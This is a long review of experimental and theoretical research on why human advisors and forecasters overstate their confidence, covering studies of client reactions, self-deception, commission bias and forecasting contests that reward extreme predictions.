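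*Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), a blog post by an economist, quotes at length the results of studies by Gaertig and Simmons. In the first six studies, people predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games and earned more if they were right. The advice they received was always good, because Gaertig and Simmons based it on well-calibrated betting markets. Participants gave lower ratings to advisors who began with "I am not sure but". However, they rated a statement that the Chicago Cubs had a 57% chance of winning higher than a flat statement that the Cubs would win. They were also no less likely to follow the uncertain advice. They did like predictions that used the word "probably" less than flat predictions.

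Gaertig and Simmons also asked people to choose between two advisors. When the second advisor gave approximate chances and the first gave flat predictions, 82.4% chose the second. When the advisors swapped styles, only 16.2% chose the second.

Gaertig and Simmons concluded that advisors have no realistic incentive to be overconfident, but their comparison does not support a conclusion that broad. People know that baseball is unpredictable, so a prediction stated as certain is not very credible. An advisor whose real estimate is 57% could exaggerate by saying 75%, without claiming certainty. In a laboratory version of the study, people preferred uncertain advice to certain advice more strongly when the stated probability was higher. So although the studies suggest that clients don't mind hearing probabilities, a client may still choose an advisor who says a share has a 95% chance of rising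 over one who says 70%.

### Ranges make advice slightly more persuasive

Gaertig and Simmons later measured whether people follow advice that comes with a range, in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*. Across 12 studies, 17,615 participants made a forecast and then saw the best guess of a statistical model or, in two studies, a human advisor. Some participants, chosen at random, also saw a range. For example, the model might predict 45 total points in a football game, with a 75% chance that the total would be between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, participants then chose whether their own forecast or the advice would determine their bonus.

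In the sports studies, adding a range made people about 3 percentage points more likely to choose the advice. In the largest study, with 3,842 participants, the share who chose it rose from 30.4% to 33.1%. When people guessed the preferences of survey respondents with help from a human advisor, the share rose from 34.8% to about 41%. The effect was positive in 11 of the 12 studies and statistically significant in seven. It is small, but if people generally preferred certainty, adding a range would have made them less likely to choose the advice.

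Ranges did not make people better at judging advice, though. In one study, Gaertig and Simmons gave half the participants deliberately poor advice, and adding a range increased the appeal of good and poor advice by about the same amount.

These studies also leave open whether an overprecise range would have been more persuasive than an honest one. An overprecise advisor might say there is a 75% chance of between 40 and 50 points when the honest range is 30 to 60. Gaertig and Simmons calculated most of their ranges from data or betting odds and took the rest from published COVID-19 models. Participants also chose between the advice and their own guess, not between rival advisors. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, where advisors did compete, overconfidence helped them sell their advice.

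### Reflective clients can see high confidence as a bad sign

Clients also differ in what they infer from confidence. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of problems with tempting wrong answers, to measure how reflective people were. Less reflective people took high confidence as a sign of expertise. More reflective people tended to take it as a sign of incompetence and considered moderately confident advisors more expert. The pattern appeared both when people judged one forecaster and when they chose between forecasters, on topics including finance and sports.

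The reflective clients no longer preferred moderation when the situation itself seemed highly certain. This is sensible, since an advisor who is 95% sure about an easy question may be right. But it gives advisors another way to exaggerate, by persuading the client that the question is easy.

Palmeira and Heath also found that people see an advisor as more expert when the advisor's confidence varies from one prediction to the next. An advisor who says 90%, 60% and 75% about three shares can therefore seem more expert than one who says 85% each time, despite being less confident on average, because the first seems to know which predictions are safer. Clients should want this sharpness if the predictions really do differ in how safe they are, but an advisor could also invent the differences.

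Advisors who serve reflective clients thus have some reason to be modest. *Cheap talk and credibility* found that clients also penalize confident errors when they discover them. Whether advisors respond to such penalties is a separate question.

### An experiment in which confidence cost advisors clients

Van Zant recruited 216 people online to make predictions about ten real but unnamed stocks. They saw each stock's price at the start of 12 consecutive months and predicted whether it would be above or below a reference price a month later. They then stated the chance that they were right, from 50% to 100%, and learned the outcome before moving on to the next stock.

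Van Zant randomly assigned some participants to make these judgments privately and others to be advisors. Each advisor believed that a partner with only three months of prices would see the advisor's confidence and decide whether to pay a small fee for the prediction. Each time the partner paid, the advisor earned a ticket in a raffle for $50. The partner would learn whether each prediction had been right, even without buying it.

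The partner was in fact an algorithm. Van Zant based it on the choices of 101 people who had played the client in an earlier study, and made sure it penalized overconfidence overall. In the first round, when the client had no track record to judge, each extra percentage point of confidence raised the advisor's odds of being hired by 5%. From then on, confidence made no difference if the advisor's last prediction had been right, but if it had been wrong, each extra point of confidence in that prediction cut the odds of being hired by 5%.

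After the first round, each extra percentage point of confidence in a wrong prediction reduced an advisor's odds of being hired in the next round by 5%. For example, if an advisor who said 70% and was wrong had a one-in-three chance of being hired, saying 90% instead would have lowered that chance to about 15%. When the prediction was right, higher confidence did not improve the advisor's chance. Van Zant calculated that for a typical advisor near the end of the game, stating about 14 points less confidence would have raised the chance of being hired in the next round by 11%.

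This rule penalized justified confidence too, so it was not a proper scoring rule. An advisor who understood the rule and cared only about being hired would have said 50% in every round after the first, even when fairly sure of the answer. The experiment therefore tests whether a penalty makes advisors less confident, not whether it makes them honest.

Across both groups, participants were 81% confident on average but right 53% of the time. The advisors were about 0.32 standard deviations more overconfident than the people judging privately (95% interval 0.05 to 0.59). The gap was still there in the tenth round, after nine rounds of feedback.

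The advisors' average confidence was about 82%, which implies roughly 79% for the private group, a gap of about three percentage points. Both groups were overconfident by more than 20 points, so most of the advisors' overconfidence did not come from having clients.

People judging privately became slightly less overconfident after an error, while advisors' overconfidence did not change. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.085), so it is only weak evidence that having a client made people less responsive to their mistakes.

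### Why the advisors inflated their confidence

The advisors may have been exaggerating on purpose, or they may have come to believe their own numbers. Van Zant investigated this in three more experiments in which the same people gave judgments both publicly and privately. The table shows how much more overconfident they were in public, in standard deviations. A negative number means they were less overconfident in public.

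| Task | People | What encouraged self-promotion | Gap with it | Gap without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock predictions | 362 | Wording about the advisor's own accuracy | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Stock predictions | 220 | Payment for being hired | 0.49 | −0.18 |
| Ranges for people's weights | 360 | Payment for seeming expert | 0.15 | −0.11 |

All three gaps in the "with" column are statistically significant, and none of those in the "without" column is.

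In the first of these experiments, half the advisors stated the chance that "I can accurately tell you" whether the price would be above a certain level. The other half stated the chance that it would be above or below that level. These are nearly the same question, but the first draws attention to the advisor's competence, and advisors who answered it were more overconfident in public. Afterward, everyone judged the same stocks again in private, under a version of the Brier score that rewarded honest reports, and the earlier difference in wording had no clear effect. In the second experiment, paying advisors for being hired also raised their overconfidence in public but not in later private judgments.

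Van Zant concludes that the advisors deliberately inflated their confidence. That is the best reading of these two experiments, but everyone in them had played an advisor, so the results could not show whether the role itself had changed everyone's beliefs. The weight-guessing experiment supports the conclusion less clearly, because people whom Van Zant paid for seeming expert also gave somewhat narrower ranges in private. That difference could have been chance (p = 0.078), and people in that experiment were not rewarded for being accurate in private.

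The last study was a survey of 94 people who advise others for a living, in fields such as finance, law and sales. Each described one occasion when convincing someone of their expertise mattered for their job or pay, and another when it did not. They admitted conveying more confidence than they knew was justified on 37% of the occasions when it mattered and 16% of those when it did not. Van Zant promised larger charitable donations for more truthful answers, but the advisors may still have underreported a practice that makes them look bad, or misremembered it.

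*Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* reports that people in the 2018 studies preferred a stated chance of an event to a flat prediction, but rated "I am X% confident" no better than a flat prediction. This suggests a simple remedy, which is to ask advisors how likely an event is instead of how confident they are. Advisors should lose little by answering this way.

### Exaggerating to help the client

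Some advisors may exaggerate for the client's sake. Suppose a client's guesses are right 55% of the time and the advisor's 70%, but the client ignores anyone who sounds less than 80% sure. If the advisor claims to be 80% sure, the client follows the advice and is right 70% of the time instead of 55%. The exaggeration does harm only if the client also takes the 80% literally.

*Confidently at your service* (Haran, Mazar and colleagues, 2022) reports that advisors alter their stated confidence to be helpful. *Trust is a two way street* cites it as evidence that advisors inflate their confidence to influence the person deciding. The two descriptions are compatible, because an advisor may seek influence in order to help.

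In Van Zant's experiment on payment for being hired, advisors who earned nothing from being hired did not inflate their confidence at all. This shows that helpfulness does not explain the inflation in that experiment, but helpfulness might still lead advisors to exaggerate in other situations. The client in the experiment used the stated confidence to decide whether the prediction was worth a fee, so an advisor who wanted to help had good reason to give an honest number, because an inflated one might lead the client to waste money. An advisor who sees a client about to reject good advice might instead exaggerate in order to help.

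A client would have to address the two motives differently. Paying advisors a salary instead of a commission removes a financial reason to exaggerate, but it doesn't help with an advisor who exaggerates because clients ignore honest advice. That advisor might stop if the client gave more weight to advice stated with modest confidence.

### How strong and clear a penalty would have to be

The stock experiment shows that advisors can still inflate their confidence somewhat when a client penalizes overconfidence. It does not show that penalties have no effect, because Van Zant did not include a group of advisors whose client rewarded overconfidence throughout. Those advisors might have inflated their confidence much more.

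The algorithm's choices were partly random, so overconfidence was more closely linked to losing the client for some advisors than for others. In an unplanned analysis, Van Zant used this variation to look for a penalty strong enough to curb overconfidence. For each advisor, Van Zant calculated the correlation between overconfidence in one round and rejection in the next. It averaged 0.25, similar to the correlations of 0.23 and 0.28 between overconfidence and lost credibility that Van Zant takes from *Cheap talk and credibility*. Even the 31 advisors whose correlation exceeded 0.4 were more overconfident in the last round than people judging privately. Only 16 advisors had a correlation above 0.5, too few to show whether they had adjusted.

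An advisor had at most nine rounds in which to notice the correlation of 0.4, and over so few rounds even a correlation of 0.6 could easily arise by chance. The advisors may therefore have failed to respond because they could learn so little, not because they were determined to sound confident regardless of the consequences. They may have started out believing that confidence gets advisors hired, which was true in the first round, and seen too little to change their minds. Van Zant acknowledges that the feedback was noisy, and that advisors might have learned from a client who always rejected them after a confident error and always hired them after a well-calibrated prediction.

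An experimenter could separate these explanations by telling some advisors at the start how the client would decide. If those advisors lowered their confidence, the others had been missing information. If they still sounded surer than people judging privately, habit would be a better explanation. Using real clients would also help, because the algorithm could not question advisors or explain a rejection.

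Outside the laboratory, penalties are usually harder to notice. Van Zant points out that clients often avoid confronting an advisor they distrust, and may say instead that they can no longer afford the fee. An advisor who loses a client through overconfidence but hears that excuse has no reason to be less confident with the next one.

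## When advisors come to believe their own inflated claims

The advisors in Van Zant's stock experiments mostly seem to have known that the numbers they gave clients were inflated. But an advisor would find it easier to believe the inflated number than to exaggerate knowingly, which requires him to keep both numbers in mind and look comfortable while stating the one he doesn't believe.

### Why believing a claim might help to sell it

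von Hippel and Trivers argue in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011) that people evolved to deceive themselves because this helps them deceive others. Their argument starts from the idea that liars give themselves away. Someone who knows he is exaggerating may show it in his face or his manner, and the effort of hiding the truth may slow him down. If listeners notice these signs and trust him less, he would do better to believe the exaggeration, because he would then have nothing to hide. He might also get off more lightly if the claim turned out to be false, since people tend to forgive an honest mistake more readily than a lie.

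The argument also requires that people can inflate their own confidence, which sounds paradoxical because the same person has to be both deceiver and deceived. Von Hippel and Trivers answer that some memories and attitudes are unconscious, so one part of the mind can hold information that another part lacks. A simpler answer is that people can fail to take in unwelcome evidence. For example, a student who never dwells on the test questions she guessed doesn't form an accurate estimate of her score, so she doesn't have to hide one from herself.

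Finally, the gain from persuading people has to outweigh the harm from acting on a false belief. An advisor who overrates his skill at picking shares may attract more clients, but he may also lose his own savings.

The premise that liars give themselves away is open to doubt. In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017) note that people in laboratory studies are only somewhat better than chance at spotting lies. If listeners hardly ever catch liars, liars gain little by believing their own lies. Schwardmann and van der Weele reply that laboratory studies may understate the risk of being caught, because recruiters and loan officers often train to detect deception and spouses have had years of practice.

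### Measuring beliefs before the sales pitch

To test the hypothesis, experimenters have to choose at random who will try to persuade somebody, and pay everyone to state their beliefs accurately in private. They should measure these beliefs before the attempt to persuade, because afterward people may repeat what they told their audience to seem consistent, or their own arguments may have convinced them.

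Schwardmann and van der Weele ran such a test with 288 people in Munich. Participants had ten minutes to solve 15 visual puzzles from an intelligence test, and the experimenters ranked them within groups of four without telling them their ranks. Half the participants then learned that they would be "contestants" in face-to-face interviews. A contestant would earn 15 euros if a randomly selected interviewer, called an employer, ranked them in the top two of their group. The other half heard nothing about interviews at this point and later played the employers.

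Everyone then privately stated their chance of being in the top two. To reward honesty, the experimenters let participants win 3 euros either by being in the top two or through a lottery whose chance of winning was drawn at random by a computer. Participants got the lottery only if its chance was higher than the one they had stated. Someone who believed her chance was 60% but said 80% would therefore miss a lottery with a 70% chance, which she would have preferred.

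On average, contestants gave themselves a 62.0% chance of being in the top two, compared with 57.8% for the others. Both averages should have been 50%, because half of all participants were in the top two. The prospect of persuading somebody therefore explains about a third of the contestants' overconfidence, which here means an inflated view of their rank, not overprecision about a forecast. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049), but it was larger in a repeat with 400 people, at 60.8% against 54.4% (p = 0.006). *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) puts the effect across both experiments at 6 percentage points, or 0.31 standard deviations.

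The payment for accuracy did little to discourage exaggeration. If the computer was equally likely to draw any percentage, overstating one's chance by 5 points cost less than half a cent on average. Still, the answers were confidential, so contestants had no obvious reason to exaggerate. They might have done so to avoid looking like liars to the experimenters, who would see both their private estimates and their later claims. But in the repeat, contestants who gave the same number in public and private did not account for the effect. Weak evidence suggested that the effect was larger among people who thought confidence helps in an interview, as the hypothesis implies.

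### Whether believing it worked

To test whether confidence made contestants more persuasive, Schwardmann and van der Weele gave them a hint about their results. Each contestant saw a ball that had a 75% chance of being black if they were in the top two and a 25% chance if they were not. Among contestants with the same result, the color was random, but it strongly affected their confidence.

Contestants then met four employers in turn and told each, in a single sentence, their chance of being in the top two. Employers had a few seconds to look at them before writing down their own estimate, and earned money for accuracy. In the sessions where employers had no special training, a black ball raised a contestant's rating by 5.7 points out of 100. That is 0.32 points for each extra point of private confidence (95% interval roughly 0.07 to 0.57). Most of this advantage remained when contestants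 stated the same number, so employers seem to have responded to how contestants spoke as well as what they said.

This supports the hypothesis, but the reward for self-deception was small. A contestant whose private confidence rose by 5 points would be rated about 1.6 points higher. Employers also gave about 0.28 points more for each extra point of confidence a contestant claimed out loud. If the claim itself caused this, a contestant could have gained as much by claiming about 6 points more confidence without believing it.

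Most contestants also exaggerated knowingly, so self-deception did not replace lying in this experiment. After seeing the ball, they privately put their chance at 58% on average, while the published estimates imply that they told employers it was about 74%. This 16-point gap is much larger than the 4 to 6 points that came from expecting to persuade.

Two further tests gave the hypothesis less support. In a third of the original sessions, employers took a three-minute course in spotting lies, which should have made sincerity more valuable. By chance, only 2 of the 48 contestants in those sessions were outside the top two and saw a black ball, so the results are little evidence either way. In the repeat, some contestants learned about the interviews only after giving their private estimates. Those who had known earlier did no better in the interviews, perhaps because the others were almost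 as confident by the end.

### Choosing which evidence to look at

People could become more confident by choosing flattering evidence. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Strategically delusional* with 600 people online and 100 students in Australia. Everyone took a general-knowledge test. Half then estimated their scores, with rewards for the most accurate estimates, while the other half wrote an essay to persuade reviewers that they had done well. Each group then did the other task.

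Before starting the first task, a third of the online participants and all of the students could choose ten questions and find out whether they had answered them correctly. Online, people preparing to persuade had answered 80% of their chosen questions correctly, compared with 67% for people preparing to estimate their score. Among students, the figures were 75% and 62%.

The online difference, however, came from the participants preparing to estimate their score, who chose questions they had done worse on, by about 12 points. This is a sensible way to be accurate, because people learn little from checking answers they are already sure of. Those preparing to persuade saw a fair sample of their answers, with almost the same share correct as on the whole test. Only the students showed the bias the hypothesis predicts. Students preparing to persuade saw results 12 points better than their true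 record, while those preparing to estimate saw results 5 points worse.

People who wrote the essay first also gave higher estimates of their scores. Online, the difference was 0.65 correct answers, or 0.11 standard deviations. But online participants underestimated their scores on average, so the essay writers' estimates were more accurate, falling short by 0.6 answers instead of 1.4. Among the students, the essay writers overestimated by 1.3 answers and the others underestimated by 1.6.

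These estimates came after the essay, so they cannot separate the effect of expecting to persuade from the effect of writing a page of arguments in one's own favor. The choice of feedback came before the essay, so it is better evidence about expectations. Soldà and colleagues also estimate that higher confidence made essays more persuasive, but this assumes that task order affected the essays only through the writers' beliefs. They acknowledge that this assumption is restrictive.

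### Debaters who draw a side

Advisors often have to defend a recommendation as well as their own ability. Competitive debating is convenient for studying this because the organizers randomly assign debaters to argue for or against a motion. Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare, without doing research, and answered questions just before and just after the debate.

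Some questions were about facts that would help one side. For a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, one question was whether more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in Europe's passport-free zone. Debaters also estimated the chance that the proposing side would win at least half of the other debates on the motion. This estimate excluded their own debate, so it did not depend on how well they thought they could argue. Both kinds of answer could win a cash prize under a proper scoring rule. Debaters also divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

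The table shows how much further the proposing side leaned toward the motion than the opposing side.

| Measure | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that helpful facts are true | 7 points | about 5 points |
| Chance that proposers win other debates | 6 points | about 8 points |
| Donation to a sympathetic charity (nine steps) | 0.1 step, not significant | about a quarter of a step |

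The first two gaps before the debate equal 0.26 and 0.23 standard deviations. These gaps are between opposing sides, so each side moved only 3 or 4 points if both moved equally. This shift is modest, but it took 15 minutes, and the debaters knew their positions had been assigned at random. An hour of hearing the other side's arguments did not remove the shift. More experienced and successful debaters were less biased about the facts, but no less confident in their side.

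At two tournaments, the experimenters offered randomly chosen teams a prize of 50 euros for accuracy instead of 5. The larger prize did not reduce the bias about facts, and any reduction in confidence was too small to distinguish from chance. However, even with the larger prize, misstating a belief by 7 points cost only about 25 cents on average, so a much larger prize might still have an effect.

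Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters put more effort into finding arguments for their own side, and that this partly explains the bias. Someone who spends 15 minutes collecting reasons for a motion has an unbalanced set and may forget to correct for that, so the debaters may not have been motivated to deceive themselves. Whatever the cause, debaters whose beliefs matched their side received higher scores from the judges.

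### Advisors who earn a commission

Schwardmann and colleagues also list two experiments closer to an advisor's work. In one, by Chen and Gesche, advisors offered a commission for recommending an asset were 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves. Salesmanship is unlikely to explain this, because the advisors had their own money at stake, but the experiment had only 99 participants.

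In *Bribing the Self*, Gneezy and colleagues varied when 900 online participants learned about a commission. Advisors who learned which asset paid the commission before they examined the options gave more biased advice than those who examined the options first. The timing also made a 34-percentage-point difference in the share of advisors who thought the client would prefer the commissioned asset, according to Schwardmann and colleagues.

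An advisor who was simply willing to lie for money would have recommended the commissioned asset in either case, because the commission was the same. The difference suggests that advisors found it easier to give biased advice when they had not yet formed an honest opinion that contradicted it. But Gneezy and colleagues did not pay advisors for accurate beliefs about what clients would prefer, so some may have been making excuses for advice they knew was bad.

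### Why Van Zant's advisors kept their private doubts

Van Zant's advisors exaggerated but showed little sign of believing their own claims, while the Munich contestants exaggerated and believed what they said. This may be partly because the two groups had to be confident about different things. A contestant who has just taken a test without seeing the score can remember the puzzles that went well and forget the rest. A debater can collect arguments for one side. But an advisor predicting an unnamed stock from a year of prices has very little to reinterpret and no personal stake in that stock being a good one.

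Whether advisors come to believe their own claims may also depend on whether the audience can see or hear them. Van Zant's advisors sent a number to a client who could do neither, so the client had no chance to notice signs of lying, such as a nervous smile. If self-deception exists to hide such signs, it would have been useless there. This fits the smaller effect on belief when participants persuaded reviewers in writing, but those participants also faced a different test, so the comparison is only suggestive.

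The Munich experiment was also better able to detect a change in belief because it included a group of people who did not expect to persuade anyone, which Van Zant's private follow-ups lacked.

Over a career, it is also hard for advisors to keep their confidence in themselves separate from their confidence in a prediction. Suppose an advisor's predictions come true 55% of the time, but years of telling clients about his skill have convinced him that they come true 70% of the time. He will then sincerely put the chance that his next prediction is right at 70%. None of these experiments followed advisors long enough to show whether this happens.

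### Penalties and sincere advisors

Suppose two advisors are each deciding whether to tell a client that a share has a 95% chance of rising, when the evidence supports 70%. The bold claim would bring in an extra $100 in fees but cost the advisor $1,000 if the share falls. The first advisor believes the chance is 70%, so he expects an average penalty of $300 and would do better to tone down the claim. The second sincerely believes it is 95%, so he makes the claim because he expects an average penalty of only $50, which is less than the extra fee.

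The client could deter the second advisor by raising the penalty above $2,000. But an advisor who was justifiably 95% sure would make the same calculation and hold back too. So a penalty large enough to stop sincere overconfidence also discourages sharp forecasts that the evidence supports.

Penalties that depend on intent may encourage self-deception. If a client or a court treats an honest mistake more leniently than a lie, an advisor is safer believing what he says. Schwardmann and van der Weele similarly worry that if employers try harder to detect exaggeration, applicants might respond by convincing themselves more thoroughly.

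Protecting the advisor's judgment before he has a reason to distort it may work better. The experiment by Gneezy and colleagues suggests having advisors examine and rate products before they learn which ones pay a commission. A firm could also choose which past predictions its advisors review, so that they can't look only at their successes. However, Soldà and colleagues found no clear evidence that people's beliefs were less biased when the experimenters chose the feedback. Neither measure would help much with an advisor who has sold the same product for ten years, because he already knows what it pays, so his client would do better to ask someone who earns nothing from the sale.

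## Why forecasting contests reward extreme predictions

Unlike an advisor who has come to believe his own inflated claim, a contestant in a forecasting contest may judge the evidence correctly and still report something else, because many contests reward only those who score best. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) give several examples in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, gave its top 2% the title of "superforecaster" and paid for their travel to a conference. Netflix offered $1 million to the team whose algorithm best predicted how users would rate movies. Kaggle, which runs machine-learning competitions, ranks the models people submit, and recruiters use the rankings to find people to hire.

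The organizer may well use a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, under which forecasters get the best expected score by reporting honestly. But a contestant who wants the prize needs the best chance of finishing first, and honest reporting may not provide it.

### Two forecasters and a chance of rain

Suppose two forecasters both believe, correctly, that there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. Whoever gets the lower Brier score wins a prize, and a coin toss settles ties. If both say 70%, each has a 50% chance of winning. But if one says 71%, she gets the better score whenever it rains, so she wins 70% of the time. The extra percentage point worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.0001.

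Her rival can reply with 72%, and so on until both say 100%. They are then tied again, and neither wants to back down, because a forecaster who says anything less than 100% will win only if it stays dry, which happens 30% of the time. Each forecaster's expected Brier score has worsened from 0.21 to 0.30, but their chances of winning are the same as when both were honest. The prize rule alone is enough to cause this race, while a similar race between competing advisors depends on clients who like confidence.

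Exaggerating can improve a forecaster's chance of winning even when the forecasters disagree. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance and one who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only when the event does not happen, so she gives herself a 20% chance of winning. If she instead reports something above 90%, she wins whenever the event happens, which raises her estimate to 80%.

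Larger contests also produce contrarians. Suppose everybody believes that the chance of rain is 70%. When three forecasters all say 100%, each wins a third of the time. If one of them gave a lower number, she would win only on dry days, which is slightly worse at 30% of the time. When four say 100%, each wins only a quarter of the time, so one of them does better by giving a lower number. At first 99% is low enough, but another forecaster could then undercut her with 98%, and only a forecast of 0% can't be undercut. The table shows where contests of different sizes settle when everybody holds this 70% belief.

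| Forecasters | Reports | Average report | Average expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Both say 100% | 100% | 0.30 |
| 3 | All say 100% | 100% | 0.30 |
| 4 | Three say 100%, one says 0% | 75% | 0.40 |
| 10 | Seven say 100%, three say 0% | 70% | 0.42 |

In the contest with ten forecasters, each wins 10% of the time and nobody can gain by switching sides. All ten privately hold the same accurate belief, but they split into two camps whose reports contradict each other. The average of their reports is also accurate, although none of them reported it.

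The contrarians have the worst expected score, at 0.70. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) describes the general tactic as accepting a worse expected score to make the actual score more variable, since only an exceptionally good score wins.

Real contestants can estimate what their rivals believe, even though they do not know it exactly. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won Kaggle's 2017 contest to predict college basketball games. He modeled both the games and the forecasts his competitors were likely to submit, and searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five and winning a prize. One winner does not show how common this strategy is, but Witkowski and colleagues point out that it diverts effort from predicting the games to predicting rivals.

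### When winning is only part of the reward

Forecasters usually care about accuracy as well as rank. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models two such forecasters who each report a probability for the same event. Each gets a payment under a proper scoring rule plus a bonus for beating the other. The bonus can be money or just the satisfaction of winning. In this model, a competitive forecaster should typically exaggerate toward 0 or 100%.

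A simplified example shows how far. A forecaster earns $100 minus $100 times her Brier score, and a further $50 if she beats her rival. She has no idea what the rival will say, so she treats every number from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If she believes the chance of rain is p and reports r, she beats the rival on a wet day with probability r and on a dry day with probability 1 − r. Her best report turns out to be

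r = p + (bonus / $200) × (2p − 1).

A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening should say 80% if the bonus is $50, 90% if it is $100, and 100% if it is $150. If she believes the chance is 30%, she should say 20% for the $50 bonus. If she believes it is 50%, she has no reason to exaggerate in either direction.

A forecaster trying to win a contest may report an 80% chance when she believes the chance is 70%. If her beliefs are well calibrated, only 70% of these events will happen, and her record will look overconfident. Lichtendahl and Winkler point out that well-calibrated forecasters can appear overconfident for this reason. A poor calibration record in a contest is therefore weak evidence of overprecision.

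Lichtendahl and Winkler also show that a decision maker who knows about the exaggeration can correct for it. In the example, someone who knows the size of the bonus can work back from a forecast of 80% to a belief of 70%. The correction is less useful at the extremes. With a $50 bonus, every forecaster who believes the chance is above about 83% will say 100%, so the decision maker cannot tell an 85% belief from a 99% one.

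In *Why Gurus Go to Extremes*, LeCompte uses this result to advise investors to shift market gurus' stated probabilities toward 50%. That is sensible if the guru is exaggerating in the direction of his own belief. But it would not go far enough for the contrarian in the rain contest, who states 0% but believes 70%.

### Contests for the closest number

Many contests ask for a single number, such as next year's growth rate, and reward whoever comes closest. Exaggeration then means giving a number too far from what other people expect, and the forecaster may not state a probability. Witkowski and colleagues describe three forecasters guessing a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If all three say 0.5, each wins a third of the time. If one says 0.49 instead, she wins almost half the time, because her guess is the closest whenever the number falls below it.

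*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) compares contests like these with a different motive, gaining a reputation for being well informed. In its model, all forecasters share some public information about a quantity, and each also has a private estimate that may be wrong. An honest forecast is a weighted average of the two. The honest weight on the private estimate is τ / (τ + ν), where τ is the precision (one divided by the variance) of the private estimate and ν is the precision of the public information.

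Suppose public information points to 2% growth, a forecaster's private estimate is 4%, and each has a standard deviation of one percentage point. The honest forecast is then 3%. The table shows the results of Ottaviani and Sørensen's formulas for this case.

| What the forecaster wants | Weight on private estimate | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 3.00% |
| To win a very large contest | 0.62 | 3.24% |
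| Reputation, with a market that expects honesty | 0.25 | 2.50% |

The contest weight is (√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ) / 2ν. A forecaster who moves slightly away from 3% barely reduces her chance of being right, because her bell-shaped belief peaks at 3% and is nearly flat there. The other forecasters cluster around 2%, so if she moves away from them and is right, she shares the prize with fewer people. She stops at 3.24% because going further would reduce her chance of being right by too much, and because the others are spreading out too.

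Someone who took her forecast at face value would overestimate how much she trusts her private estimate. She could honestly give that estimate a weight of 0.62 only if it were about 1.6 times as precise as it is.

A forecaster who cares about her reputation instead makes her forecast less extreme. Suppose her private estimate of growth is 4%, but her honest forecast is about 3%. If she says 3% and the market assumes she is honest, it can work out her private estimate and will later judge her by how close that estimate was to actual growth. She would prefer the market to think her private estimate was 3%, because that is roughly the growth she expects. She therefore says 2.5%, the honest forecast for someone with that estimate.

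If the market understands this tactic, it will not take a forecast of 2.5% at face value, and the tactic fails. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that the forecaster then cannot credibly convey everything she knows. In one equilibrium, she reports only whether her private estimate is above or below 2%, and the market reads "above" as a forecast of about 2.56%. This forecast is unbiased but much vaguer than the honest one.

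This result depends on forecasters not knowing how good they are. Talented forecasters have better private information, so their honest forecasts differ more from the public expectation. A forecaster who knows her own ability can therefore look talented by exaggerating. Experienced advisors may have this incentive, because they have had years to learn how good they are.

Reputation can thus push forecasts toward or away from the consensus, while a contest with many entrants pushes them away from it. The two motives leave different patterns in forecast errors, and economists have looked for these patterns in the records of professional forecasters and analysts. A later handbook chapter by Marinovic and coauthors (2013) combines both motives with bias in a single model that researchers can fit to such records.

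Exaggeration by individuals can make a crowd more accurate. When honest forecasters all rely on the same public information, averaging their forecasts gives that information too much weight. If growth turns out to be 4% and there are many forecasters, their private errors cancel, so the average honest forecast is 3% and the average contest forecast is 3.24%. According to Witkowski and colleagues, the average of strategic forecasts is also more accurate than the average of honest ones in the model from *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds*. They add that more sophisticated ways of combining forecasts beat simple averages in practice and can make good use of honest reports. A client who follows only one forecaster gets an exaggerated forecast without the benefit of averaging.

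### A laboratory test of the reputation theory

*Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2022) tested the reputation theory with 94 people at Bocconi University. The experiment did not include a contest, so it provides no evidence about the rain example or the prize for the closest number.

Each participant played either a reporter or an evaluator. The computer drew a ball from an urn. The ball had a colored shell and a hidden colored core. In an informative urn, the shell always matched the core, and in an uninformative urn, the shell's color was unrelated to the core's. The reporter saw only the shell and did not know which type of urn the ball came from. She reported the shell's color to the evaluator, who then saw the core and estimated the chance that the urn was informative. The higher this estimate, the more the reporter earned. Reporters could report an orange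 shell as blue, but could not report a blue shell as orange.

When 60% of the cores were blue, an orange shell meant that the core was probably orange (67%), so a reporter whose evaluator trusted her did best by telling the truth. When 80% were blue, the core was probably blue (57%) even if the shell was orange. The reporter then had reason to hide an orange shell, because an orange report followed by a blue core would prove that her information was worthless.

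After some practice, reporters chose to be truthful 49% of the time in the first case and 37% in the second. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but reporters often misreported even when honesty would have paid slightly better. About 41% of reporters misreported most of the time in both cases, and 30% were mostly truthful in both, perhaps because they disliked lying. Only 15% switched between honesty and misreporting as the theory predicts.

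The evaluators should have given blue reports less weight when blue cores made up 80% of the total than when they made up 60%, because more of the blue reports were false. Instead, they rated a correct blue report 26 points above an incorrect one in the 80% case, compared with 19 points in the 60% case. When Meloso and colleagues replaced the evaluators with a computer that treated every report as truthful, reporters in the 60% case learned to tell the truth.

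These reporters hid evidence that went against the common expectation. If several advisors did the same, their client would hear more agreement than the evidence supports and might become too certain, even if no advisor exaggerated a number. In Bocconi University's *Why Pundits Can Be Unreliable*, Ottaviani advises firms to trust experts more when the outcome is uncertain. Nunnari recommends judging experts by how accurate they turn out to be.

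### Paying for scores and asking more questions

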